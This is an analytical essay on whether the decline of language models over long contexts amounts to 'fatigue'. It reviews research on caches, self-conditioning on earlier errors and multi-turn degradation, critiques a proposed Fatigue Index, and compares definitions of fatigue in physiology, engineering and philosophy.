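A vector can hold far more information than a token. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits, although a network can probably use only a small part of that. Two sessions could show the same text after different numbers of silent steps, but have different caches and produce different next words.

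It may still be possible to rebuild the cache. Running the same weights on the same prompt for the same number of silent steps gives the same vectors, provided the software also saves the seed of any random noise it adds. Mistakes could build up over many silent steps because each vector is the input to the next. Written reasoning has the same weakness, but a reader could find the mistake there.

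### Whether any of these declines grows with use

Injection has no built-in tendency to get worse, because the experimenter adds the vector to a fixed set of tokens, and the cache entries for those tokens stay the same however much text the model processes afterwards.

The mismatch from outdated weights can grow with the size and number of the updates, but unlike fatigue, it doesn't depend on how much work the session has done. A session that sat idle while the trainer made 32 updates would have a cache just as outdated as a busy session's, provided both caches came from the same original weights.

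Eviction comes closer to fatigue. The more text a session processes beyond its memory limit, the more it has to delete, and this can make its later answers worse in a way that isn't visible in the remaining text. But this resembles forgetting more than tiredness, because the same weights can recompute the missing entries without any rest, given the full transcript and enough memory. The old session also keeps traces of what it deleted, which a fresh session given only the surviving text would lack. Whether those traces help or harm probably depends on the question. To show something more like fatigue, an experimenter would have to find that the old session did worse than the fresh one across many unrelated tasks, and that the gap widened as the old session processed more text.

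So the cache is a state with effects of its own, and it can hold information that is not in the text. But in an unmodified transformer, it holds only what the weights compute from the tokens. Evicting cache entries cannot explain a decline measured with the full cache in place. However, users of a commercial service may not know whether the provider deletes or compresses entries. If accuracy recovers when the provider discards the cache and reprocesses the full transcript, the service's handling of the cache caused the decline, and the length of the text alone was not enough to cause it.

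## Whether decline follows the work done or the text present

A transformer session can reach the same 10,000-token context in three ways. The model can write the text one token at a time. A user can paste it in, and the model processes it in one pass. Or an engineer can copy the cache from another machine, which leaves the new session only the last token to process. All three sessions have the same weights, tokens, keys and values, so in exact arithmetic their next output is the same.

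The amount of work differs greatly. To process the whole text, each attention head makes 1 + 2 + … + 10,000, or about 50 million, comparisons between queries and keys. The figures below leave out the short prompt a model needs before it can start writing.

| Route to the context | Tokens processed | Passes through the network | Comparisons per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes it | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50,005,000 |
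| A user pastes it | 10,000 | 1 | 50,005,000 |
| An engineer loads the cache | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

The session with the loaded cache has no advantage over the others, because it continues from the same cached values. If work wore the model down, this session should do better, since it has done only about a five-thousandth of the work. An engineer could also load the cache onto a hundred machines that did none of the work of building it, and all hundred would have the same trouble with the text. The exact replays by Xin and colleagues are consistent with this for short texts.

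A transformer's output depends on earlier turns of the same conversation because those turns are part of its input. If a model made a mistake an hour ago and the mistake is still in the context, the model may well do worse now. The output does not depend on who wrote the text or, as replay shows, on earlier sessions.

### The author and the label

Chat software labels each message as coming from the user, the model or the system. Copying a whole conversation into one user message changes these labels. The copy may also lack reasoning that the service kept hidden, and the software may divide the same characters into different tokens. Pasting a text gives the model the same context as writing it did only if the labels, reasoning and tokens all stay the same.

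Whether a model points out a mistake can depend heavily on how the text containing it is labelled. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, put a wrong intermediate step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own earlier reasoning and asked the model to check the work. They then repeated the test with an extra copy of the wrong step in a message labelled as coming from the user, a tool or the system's memory. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B never pointed out the mistake when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning. It did so 60% of the time when a user message repeated the mistake and 87% when a memory message did. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and subject, the most effective label raised the rate by 23 to 93 percentage points.

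Each combination involved only 30 problems, and the relabelled versions showed the mistake twice, so the label was not the only difference. In a further test with Qwen2.5-72B, setting the copy apart with brackets or tags accounted for part of the increase, and the role label added to it. The models also often reached the right final answer without mentioning the mistake, so the experiment measures how readily they point out errors more than how well they calculate.

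A model keeps no separate record of what it wrote, so it has to rely on clues in the text and on the label that marks whose message it is. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 25 open models the same text labelled as a message from the model, the user or the system. In 13 of them, the internal representation of the text set the model's "own" message apart from the other two. Seven could also say which message was theirs. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the text had the model's label and at most 0.07 when it had another, even though the model had not necessarily written the text.

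GPT-5.2 made the same mistake in a study of real conversations. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced the model's earlier replies with unrelated filler. The filler was still labelled as the model's own, and in one case the model responded to that label by apologising for having sent garbage.

### Earlier mistakes in the text

Long tasks fail more often than short ones even if accuracy per step never declines. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a less than even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. To detect a decline, researchers have to measure the accuracy of individual steps.

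*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a running sum. The models received a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add its number to the total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so one mistake did not automatically make all later turns count as wrong.

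In tests of Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights, all but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues wrote the models' earlier answers themselves and varied the proportion that were wrong. With no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which is consistent with an effect of length alone. As they raised the proportion of errors, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, which they call self-conditioning. The number of turns and the format stayed the same, and the models had not made the mistakes themselves. The amount of work hardly differed, so the extra decline must come from the wrong numbers in the text.

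Larger models overcame only one of these problems. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with over 200 billion weights, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was free of errors, but they also got worse as the errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to produce likely continuations, and a text with many wrong sums is likely to continue with another.

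Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have favored correct answers over likely continuations. The software also removed their earlier reasoning from the history, and the models did not refer back to previous answers in the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected.

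Gemma3-12B also sustained its performance for longer when Sinha and colleagues showed it only the most recent turns, and the improvement grew as they showed it fewer. The model still had to do the same number of additions. Limiting the context works for a running sum because the latest total is all the model needs from earlier turns, but it would fail on a task that depends on an early detail.

Asking models to check their earlier answers worked less well. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks filled the context sooner, and accuracy then fell more sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited, partly because they made arithmetic errors during the checks.

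Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three tests of AI agents, and estimate that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resemble self-conditioning. These figures are rough because whether an agent's earlier step was a mistake is often a matter of judgement.

### A ledger of 400 steps

A running-sum task combines several abilities into one score. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured them separately by having Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, keep a ledger for 400 steps. Each message contained a four-character code, two whole numbers and a random string. The model had to number the entry, copy the code, add the two numbers and copy the string. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

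In 20 runs, the model made no counting errors. Its rate of errors in copying the code and adding stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5% per step, although Serval's statistics don't rule out a modest increase. But the chance of a first error in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second.

Part of this rise comes from the task's design, because a code can repeat after 150 or 300 steps only late in a run, and the model often missed these distant duplicates. It did not get worse at recognising codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier, missing 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. The rest of the rise comes from false alarms. The model wrongly called a new code a duplicate once in 3,860 cases in the first half of the runs and 39 times in 3,740 in the second, when the context contained many more codes that the model could confuse with the new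 one. So the decline was mostly in the part of the task that got harder as the text grew, while the model continued to count perfectly.

Earlier errors may not be necessary for this decline. When Serval counted only steps with no previous mistake of any kind, duplicate errors still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, but they are consistent with the drop that Sinha and colleagues found after an error-free history.

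Serval also checked whether earlier sessions affected error counts. Three repetitions of five runs, with the model unloaded from memory before each one, gave identical error counts. Without unloading, four repetitions of three runs differed by at most one error. Finishing a 400-step ledger therefore did not measurably worsen the model's performance on the next one.

Changing one number in the text had a much larger effect. At around step 100, Serval added 10 to the count in the model's own latest line. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number and was still 10 too high up to 20 steps later. This isn't surprising, since the instructions required it to keep counting. In a separate set of 20 runs with the same false number, Serval stated the correct count before every later message, and the model returned to it within two steps every time.

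In a further experiment, irrelevant text before each message disrupted the counter, even though the model could count perfectly without that text. The table shows how many of 20 runs had a counting error within 200 steps.

| Text before each message | Runs with a counting error |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Irrelevant text | 15 |
| Irrelevant text and the correct count | 0 |
| Irrelevant text and neutral words as long as the reminder | 19 |

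Reminding the model of the correct count eliminated the errors, even though it made the input slightly longer. Extra words alone were not enough, although the reminder's phrasing may have helped as well as the number it contained. A single reminder after the first mistake was less reliable. Of 15 runs that received one, eight returned to the correct count for at least five steps, but four of those later went wrong again. In five others, the model never recovered the correct count. The wrong counts were still in the history, and one correct line was often not enough to outweigh them.

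### The same information in one message or many

People often explain what they want over several messages, so a model can make mistakes before it has all the facts. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban et al. (2025) tested this effect by breaking 600 complete instructions into pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The study included more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, on tasks that included programming, mathematics and summarising documents.

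In one of the problems, a boy who wants 60 snowballs can make 20 an hour but loses two to melting every 15 minutes. He needs five hours, because eight snowballs melt each hour. A model that has been given his rate and target but not the melting rate may answer three hours, and that answer is then part of the context when the melting rate is given.

Scores were 39% lower on average when the information came in pieces over several messages. Models kept 95% of their original score when they got all the pieces in a single message, so the wording of the pieces was not the main cause. Laban and Hayashi found that models often answered too early, made assumptions about missing details and then relied too heavily on their own earlier attempts.

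They also tried repeating the information. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the user gave the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces, one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Each message repeats all the pieces so far | 61.8 | 65.3 |

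GPT-4o scored 90.9 when a single message contained all the pieces, but 76.6 when a message with the same pieces came at the end of a conversation. Because the final message was complete in both cases, the earlier conversation must account for most of the 14-point difference. That conversation included both the user's messages and the model's premature answers, and this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

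The effect also occurs in short conversations. In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable when the user split the information over two messages, and splitting it over as many as eight made little further difference. The gap between a model's best and worst runs of the same instruction also more than doubled, while its best runs got only 16% worse. Gradual exhaustion would not easily explain the large loss after two messages or the wide variation between runs.

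Reasoning did not help here, although it had helped with the running sum. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 declined about as much as the other models. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions that could mislead the model later.

Newer models still have this problem, though perhaps to a lesser degree. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. Spreading the information over several messages lowered performance by between 0.137 (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 0.224 (Qwen3-14B) on a scale from 0 to 1. They then replayed the same user messages, but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model regenerate only its last reply.

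Removing the model's earlier replies raised the average score by only 0.027 across 2,973 conversations, much less than the original loss. Scores rose by 0.223 on function-calling tasks but fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program can be useful. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 0.149. A model's earlier replies can therefore improve or worsen its performance, and they don't explain the whole loss.

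Replacing long replies with one word also shortens the context, so the researchers compared this with repeating "Acknowledged" to the length of each original reply. On 264 conversations, the short version raised scores by 0.069 and the long version by 0.068. At these lengths, the content of the earlier replies mattered much more than the amount of text.

They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. Of the 157 with a simple right or wrong answer, 48.4% had at least one reply whose replacement turned failure into success. Some of these reversals may be due to luck, because each failed conversation got several new attempts. When the researchers repeated the most influential edit from each of 60 conversations twice more, only 72% gave the same kind of result all three times.

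Huang and colleagues found that performance on multi-message mathematics problems partly recovered when they removed the model's earlier replies. In real conversations, they used another model to look for errors or unwanted habits that GPT-5.2 had carried over from its own earlier replies, and found them in about 14% of its responses. For the three most common kinds, 96 responses in all, they replaced the earlier replies with filler of the same length and had GPT-5.2 respond again. The problem disappeared every time. This result was partly guaranteed, since a model can't copy a mistake from text that is no longer there, but it shows that the length of the history alone was not enough to produce these errors.

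### Recovery after trimming

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* compares seven ways to keep the context short for agents that search the web. The table shows results in per cent for the open model Qwen3.5-397B on 100 questions from BrowseComp, a test whose answers are hard to find.

| What the agent keeps | Correct | Gave up, or gave an uncertain wrong answer | No answer before the limit | Average tool calls |
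|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 35.0 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 21.7 |
| A summary, made whenever the context reaches 32,000 tokens | 46.6 | 2.4 | 38.0 | 57.7 |
| Full search results from the last three turns only | 43.8 | 33.8 | 4.2 | 40.5 |
| Summaries of subtasks done in separate contexts | 54.0 | 6.4 | 30.4 | 57.4 |

With summaries, the agent gave up far less often even though it made more than twice as many searches and page visits. If the searching itself caused the decline, the agent should have given up more often. Some of the improvement is only apparent, because 38% of the runs now reached the 100-turn limit, and the agent might have given up on those questions later. But its accuracy also rose by 11.6 percentage points.

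A summary contains new wording that might help the agent. Keeping only recent search results is a cleaner test because it only deletes old material, and it still raised accuracy by almost nine points. By contrast, telling the agent to continue after it had given up, without changing the context, reduced these failures only from 53.4% to 53.0%.

A study of another model's agent runs found that, among contexts of similar length, the model generally gave up more often when more of its earlier steps had been unsuccessful. Among runs with a similar share of unsuccessful steps, it gave up more often when the context was longer. Both length and unsuccessful steps seem to contribute, much as length and earlier errors did in the running-sum experiment.

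Trimming an ordinary conversation often does little harm to the model's later responses. Huang and colleagues replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, which cut the context to about an eighth of its size. GPT-5, as judge, often rated the responses as good as or better than those written with the full history. But removing the whole conversation made responses much worse, because many requests refer to something the user or the model said before.

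Trimming an agent's context does not undo what the agent has already done, so a cleaner text can also be misleading. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents at 319 points where the agent had entered a wrong value in a planning task. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from the saved position, with a history written by a different model.

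When the researchers added a note that identified the mistake and gave the right value, the new model got 66% of the next few values right, compared with 51% after a note that contained no information. They also rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the right value, but left the wrong one in place. This reduced the score to 44%, from 50% with the original history. Many runs reached the step limit, particularly those with the rewritten history, so the limit may account for some of the difference.

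A second experiment, with everyday apps such as email, used messages reporting that an earlier change to the app's data had either succeeded or failed. The effect of a message depended on whether it was true. When the change had not taken place, the task completion rate was 45% with the failure message and 28% with the success message. When the change had taken place, the rate was 38% with the failure message and 49% with the success message.

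An agent's earlier work can cause trouble without wearing out the model. For example, if the agent leaves a wrong entry in a database, a fresh model that takes over the task will have to deal with the same entry.

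## The Fatigue Index and its claim to measure a state

The most developed case for calling a model fatigued is in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) define cognitive fatigue as a "measurable generation-time state" and propose a Fatigue Index to track it while the model writes. They call the term "an intentional analogy" and do not attribute cognition or experience to the model. Still, the word "state" suggests that the analogy refers to a real condition inside the network.

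### How the index works

The index combines three signals. One uses the hidden state, the list of numbers the network has computed for a token at the top layer.

| Signal | What it measures | Penalty, from 0 to 1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (*A*) | Share of last-layer attention going to the first 64 tokens of the prompt, averaged over heads | 1 − *A* | 0.40 |
| Drift (*D*) | Distance between the current hidden state and that of the last prompt token | *D* divided by a fixed cap | 0.25 |
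| Entropy (*E*) | Uncertainty about the next token | 0 if *E* is between 3.8 and 5.0, and higher the further *E* is outside that band | 0.35 |

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token. With natural logarithms, entropy in the "healthy" band is equivalent to an even choice among about 45 to 148 tokens. Below the band, the penalty is (3.8 − *E*)/3.8, where *E* is the entropy.

Suppose that at some step the model gives 10% of its attention to the start of the prompt and has an entropy of 1.9. Suppose also that the drift is half of its cap, whose value the paper does not give. The penalties are then 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and the index is

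FI = 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.66

An alert starts when the index, averaged over a few readings, rises above 0.50, and ends when the index falls below 0.40, so this step would set off an alert.

### What the index detects

Most of the tests used OPT-2.7B, a small model that Meta released in 2022. It generated 27,405 texts of up to 120 tokens in response to questions from three datasets. Marwah and colleagues compared the index with repetition, the share of tokens that exactly repeat an earlier phrase.

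| Dataset | Texts | Mean index | Repetition | Correlation, whole text | Correlation, first 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 0.815 | 40.4% | 0.848 | 0.425 |
| SQuAD | 10,000 | 0.812 | 42.3% | 0.856 | 0.375 |
| TriviaQA | 10,000 | 0.833 | 46.7% | 0.820 | 0.404 |

The index detects repetition well in this model, although the correlation of 0.94 in the paper's abstract does not match these figures. Combining its components may not add much. The full index had an AUROC of 0.976 (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) for identifying the most repetitive quarter of the HotpotQA texts, compared with 0.954 for entropy alone and 0.929 for drift alone.

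Attention has the largest weight in the index, but alone it scored 0.307, which is worse than guessing. Taken at face value, the most repetitive texts tended to have more attention on the prompt rather than less. Marwah and colleagues reply that they gave attention this weight because it reflects how well a model follows instructions, which a repetition test doesn't measure. But they have not shown that the index predicts failures to follow instructions, except when those failures appear as repetition.

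They also acknowledge other limits. Repetitive text tends to have low entropy, so the index partly overlaps with the failure it is meant to predict. The evidence is correlational, and the index may raise false alarms when a task calls for unusual entropy, such as copying a telephone number, where the model should be nearly certain of each digit.

False alarms could be common. In a separate comparison of nine models with 1 to 13 billion weights, every model's average entropy was below 3.8 and therefore outside the healthy band. Llama-2-13B-Chat had the lowest average, 0.31, and kept producing stock refusals. Marwah and colleagues call this "safety fatigue", but the entropy may be low simply because a model trained to refuse words its refusals predictably.

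The timing doesn't look much like tiredness either. On average, the index rose sharply within the first five tokens and then climbed slowly towards 0.94. Part of the initial jump is built in, because drift is zero at the start by definition and almost any new word's hidden state will differ from that of the last prompt token. With a single threshold and no smoothing, the alert also switched on or off about 20 times per text. Smoothing and separate thresholds reduced this to fewer than two, which makes the alert more practical. But a person's tiredness doesn't change as often as the unsmoothed alert did, so the raw index probably depends a good deal on which word comes next.

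Chroma's full chat histories were also nearly a thousand times as long as the longest of these texts, so even a perfect detector of repetition in OPT-2.7B would do little to explain why Claude Sonnet 4 missed two dates in a long history.

### Computing the index from a finished text

An ordinary transformer session has a state, its cache, and all three signals depend on it. But the weights and the text determine the cache, so they also determine the signals. Because of the causal mask, one pass over the finished text reproduces the original attention, hidden state and probabilities at every position, apart from rounding.

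Researchers often run the same text through a model again to take measurements. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write poems on 1,089 topics, then fed the same tokens back in after a different prompt and recorded the new probabilities. In *Counting on Thinking* (2026), the researchers passed the same text through the model again to get the attention weights, which their software had not returned.

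Marwah and colleagues write on their project page that drift is "not directly observable from output text alone". That is true for a reader, but anyone who also has the model's weights can calculate it. They could even calculate the whole index for a text written by a person rather than the model.

Earlier research on repetition suggests that such a text can score very high. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated sentences by hand and fed them to a transformer with 750 million weights. A single earlier copy made more than 90% of a sentence's tokens more probable, and further copies raised the probabilities again until they levelled off. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" from 0.03 to almost 1, which puts the entropy close to zero and the entropy penalty close to its maximum.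 A user could therefore raise the index in a fresh session by pasting in repetitive text.

Something similar happens in speech models. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports that inserting the word "purple" into the context made two models repeat it over the next 20 seconds, and that more insertions led to more repeats.

This doesn't rule out that something inside the network has got worse. As with replay, the session that reads the pasted text might be in the same bad condition as the one that wrote it. But the index would be equally high whether it tracked a harmful state or just a property of the text, so we can't tell which it tracks from a high value.

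### Signals that change without any decline

Because of dilution, attention to a fixed prompt tends to fall as text is added, however good the text is. Suppose the prompt has 64 tokens and a head attends equally to every token. The prompt gets 98% of the attention after one new token and 35% after 120. This drop alone adds about 0.25 to the index.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, found much the same in a real model. When Qwen2.5-0.5B read Wikipedia passages after an unrelated prompt, its first layer's attention to the prompt shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the text, with swings of about 30% either way. People wrote the passages, so the decline can't have been caused by the model's own writing getting worse.

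However, attention to the prompt does not always fall as a model writes. Marwah and colleagues cite *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that it falls. That study plots one attention head of LLaMA2-7B, in which attention to the prompt dropped sharply from one turn of a conversation to the next but stayed almost constant while the model wrote a single reply. The Fatigue Index tests all involve a single reply, the case in which Li and colleagues found a plateau.

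Attention is also a poor measure of how much the prompt still matters. In a small trained model, Xiang found that much of the attention to the prompt went to attention sinks, such as its first token, which carried no information specific to that prompt. The slice that the Fatigue Index uses includes the first token.

A longer prompt can produce a high attention penalty before the model has written anything. When Marwah and colleagues lengthened the context from 192 to 1,446 tokens with neutral filler, attention to the prompt slice was close to zero from the start. This low attention may well harm the answer, but prolonged writing can't have caused it.

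Drift has a related problem, because a good answer has to move on from the prompt and its hidden states will move too. The average rate of drift showed no clear trend with model size, and Marwah and colleagues suggest that larger models stay coherent while drifting. If so, how far the hidden states move matters less than where they end up, which the index doesn't measure.

Xiang's method deals with part of this problem by comparing two runs that have different prompts but the same text afterwards. Any difference between their hidden states on the shared text must come from the prompts. Marwah and colleagues compare hidden states at different points of one text, so their measure mixes any internal deterioration with the ordinary effect of processing different words.

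### Whether the decline is "non-Markovian"

Marwah and colleagues explain the weak correlation in the first 20 tokens by calling degradation "a cumulative, non-Markovian process". This seems to conflict with describing a language model as a Markov chain, in which the next-token probabilities depend only on the present context.

A model can depend on distant text and still be Markovian in its context, because the present context includes every earlier token. The Fatigue Index reduces that context to one number. Two texts could both have an index of 0.6 at token 20 when only one contains a repeated sentence, and that text would be more likely to go on repeating it. The index alone is not enough to predict what comes next, but the same is true of almost any summary that omits information.

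The term has been used this way before. Xu and colleagues discuss an earlier theory of repetition that treated language models as first-order Markov chains, in which only the latest token matters. They point out that this approximation is too simple because repetition loops depend on longer stretches of text. A model can depend on more of the text in this way without keeping a hidden record of exertion.

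The weak early correlation is poor evidence of accumulation anyway, because a short opening sample would predict the whole text imperfectly even if nothing built up. Marwah and colleagues found correlations between 0.375 and 0.425. In 120 independent tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads in the first 20 has a correlation of about 0.41 with the total. The comparison is inexact, because repetition in text does reinforce itself.

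### What the Chatsparent demonstration changed

A companion system shows users the index as the model writes and lets them intervene. In *Chatsparent*, Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues (2026) tried four interventions on Falcon-7B-Instruct, again with answers of up to 120 tokens. The table shows the results for a single HotpotQA question.

| Intervention | Mean index | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
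| None | 0.36 | 213 |
| Adjust the temperature to keep entropy near 2.8 | 0.31 | 212 |
| Insert a one-line focus check every 30 tokens | 0.31 | 228 |
| Put the prompt back in when attention to it falls below 0.01 | 0.32 | 225 |
| Rebuild the context every 50 tokens from the prompt and recent text | 0.34 | 222 |

The table doesn't measure whether the answers improved. With one question and random sampling, differences of 0.02 to 0.05 could also be due to chance. The temperature method steers entropy towards a value inside the index's healthy band, so it could lower the score without making the text better.

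The other three methods work by changing the context, so they can't show that the model recovered from anything except a bad context. Even that is doubtful for the two methods that rebuild the context. They keep the latest 128 tokens, which is more than the whole answer, so they would not have removed any of the model's own writing and at most repeated some of the prompt.

The demonstration also used a different healthy band for entropy. Its band runs from 1.5 to 3.0 and the other paper's starts at 3.8, so no value is healthy in both. Different models may need different bands, and Marwah and colleagues warn against comparing absolute values of the index across settings. But differing bands make it hard to treat a score such as 0.6 as a particular amount of fatigue.

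### Evidence that would support the state reading

An experimenter could show that an index measures more than the text by using the same approach as the injection experiments on the cache. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) describes such a test. The researchers added a random vector to the hidden states of Qwen3-14B, with either a positive or negative sign, and trained a monitor to identify the sign. The monitor succeeded even though the visible text gave no clue.

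To test whether the Fatigue Index measures a state, an experimenter could give two sessions the same text and disturb one session's cache enough to worsen its answers. If the index rose only in that session, it would be responding to an internal condition. The experimenter would still need to find such a condition occurring without deliberate interference. Systems that evict cache entries or update their weights while reading are better places to look than an unmodified transformer.

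A useful index should also beat simple monitors that look only at the output, such as a running count of repeated phrases. Marwah and colleagues list comparisons with outside monitors as future work. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) made such a comparison for AI agents, stopping runs early when a monitor predicted failure. On a shopping task with a small Qwen3 model, a monitor that read internal activations saved 41.6%, against 9.9% for one that used only the agent's behaviour. This shows that activations can be very informative, but the information may all be present in the text, with the model extracting more of it than the simple monitor does.

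Causal evidence would also help. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) identified internal features that became active during endless repetition. Amplifying one made normal text more repetitive, and suppressing it reduced repetition. These features were not specific to a breakdown, however, because they were also active during ordinary, harmless repetition. Nobody has shown that changing the Fatigue Index's signals directly, with the text held fixed, makes a model better or worse.

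A paper can use the word "fatigue" without claiming a state. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) had GPT-4o mini replace words in meaningless text according to a list of rules, in 642,430 trials. Kutomanov uses "fatigue" only to mean the drop in accuracy at later positions in the answer.

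## Whether fatigue requires a history of exertion

People usually mean more by "fatigue" than a drop in accuracy, but it is hard to say exactly what, and specialists in muscle physiology, materials science and medicine define it in conflicting ways. The differences matter here because a session can load a long cache without having done the work of building it. Such a session is not fatigued under definitions that require prior exertion, but it could be under definitions that don't.

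### Definitions from muscle, metal and medicine

Muscle physiologists usually include exertion in the definition of fatigue. The 2001 review *Spinal and supraspinal factors in human muscle fatigue* defines muscle fatigue as "an exercise-induced reduction in maximal voluntary muscle force". Someone whose grip is weak because of flu does not have muscle fatigue in this sense. *Recent advances in skeletal muscle physiology* defines it more loosely as a "reversible progressive decline in performance following activity".

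In *Respiratory Muscle Fatigue*, Roussos cites a 1990 workshop of the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute that defined fatigue as a loss, reversible by rest, of the "capacity to develop force and/or velocity" under a load. Roussos distinguishes fatigue from weakness, in which the reduction in force is fixed. Two patients might take equally feeble breaths, one because hard breathing has tired the muscles and the other because the muscles have wasted away. A doctor could not tell them apart from a single measurement and would have to measure again after rest.

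A muscle can be fatigued even if nothing is wrong with the muscle. The 2001 review also covers "central" fatigue, in which the nervous system fails to drive the muscle hard enough. Physiologists can detect it by electrically stimulating the nerve while someone pulls as hard as possible. If the muscle then pulls harder, it had strength left that the person could not use. This resembles what Bansal and colleagues found in language models, where the cache still held answers that the original queries had not retrieved. An intact cache therefore doesn't rule out fatigue, although a physiologist would still ask whether exertion had caused the failure.

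Engineers use "fatigue" for damage from repeated loading. *Fatigue* in the IADC Lexicon, a glossary for the drilling industry, quotes two standards. The American Petroleum Institute's standard for drill pipe describes a process of "progressive localized permanent structural change" under fluctuating stress, which may end in cracks or a complete break. The Norwegian body DNV's standard for offshore steel structures defines fatigue as "Degradation of the material caused by cyclic loading". A beam that sags under a constant weight is not fatigued in either sense, because the load has to vary. The drill pipe standard also calls the change permanent, while the 1990 definition requires recovery with rest, so such recovery can't be part of every kind of fatigue.

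Cancer specialists tie fatigue less closely to exertion. *The definitions, assessment, and dimensions of cancer-related fatigue* reports that the field has no agreed standard, but that researchers most often use the definition of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a US group. It describes distressing, persistent tiredness that comes with cancer or its treatment, interferes with normal life and is "not proportional to recent activity". *Prevalence of cancer related fatigue and its associated factors*, a study of patients in eastern Ethiopia, adds that the tiredness continues despite rest and can last for years. A patient may therefore be exhausted after a day in bed. But "not proportional" is weaker than "unrelated", since activity could still make the tiredness worse. The definition also still includes a cause, though the cause is cancer or its treatment rather than exercise.

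The US government's criteria for grading the side effects of treatment define fatigue without reference to a cause. *Monitoring and management of adverse effects associated with trastuzumab deruxtecan*, a consensus paper on a cancer drug, quotes the definition as "a state of generalized weakness" with too little energy for daily activities. Rest relieves the mildest grade but not grade 3.

Rudroff, Kindred and Ketelhut (2016), in *Fatigue in Multiple Sclerosis*, attribute slow progress in understanding and treating fatigue to the lack of a common definition. They propose defining it as a decrease in physical or mental performance that results from "changes in central, psychological, and/or peripheral factors". Both exertion and disease can produce such changes.

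Skau, Sundberg and Kuhn (2021), in *A Proposal for a Unifying Set of Definitions of Fatigue*, offer 13 definitions that they hope every field can use. They distinguish fatigability, a fall in performance over time spent on a task, from state fatigue, a momentary sensation of needing rest or of achieving less than one's effort should produce. They leave out explanations, such as an imbalance in a person's resources, because researchers who disagree about the explanation still need to agree on what they are explaining.

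They also point out that a stipulative definition, which lays down how to use a term, can be useful or useless but not true or false. The definition behind the Fatigue Index is stipulative. Marwah and colleagues define cognitive fatigue as a gradual loss of coherence, calibration and reliability while a model writes a long text, and they describe their axioms as design requirements, not as laws of how models work. By this definition, any model that declines in this way has cognitive fatigue, but the definition can't show that the model is in the same kind of condition as a tired person.

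### A tired person with no past

Some terms, such as "red skin", describe only a thing's present condition, while others also imply something about its cause. The philosopher Donald Davidson used sunburn as an example in 1987. Two people could have identical skin damage, but only the one who got it from the sun is sunburned, and a doctor could not tell which one that was by examining their skin. Sunburn is still a condition of the skin, even though the word also implies that the sun caused it.

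The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* quotes a test from David Lewis. If a property is intrinsic, any perfect duplicate of a thing that has it will have it too. If a duplicate of a sunburned person had never been in the sun, it would have red skin but not sunburn, so sunburn isn't intrinsic, though redness can be. The same test can show whether fatigue depends on the past.

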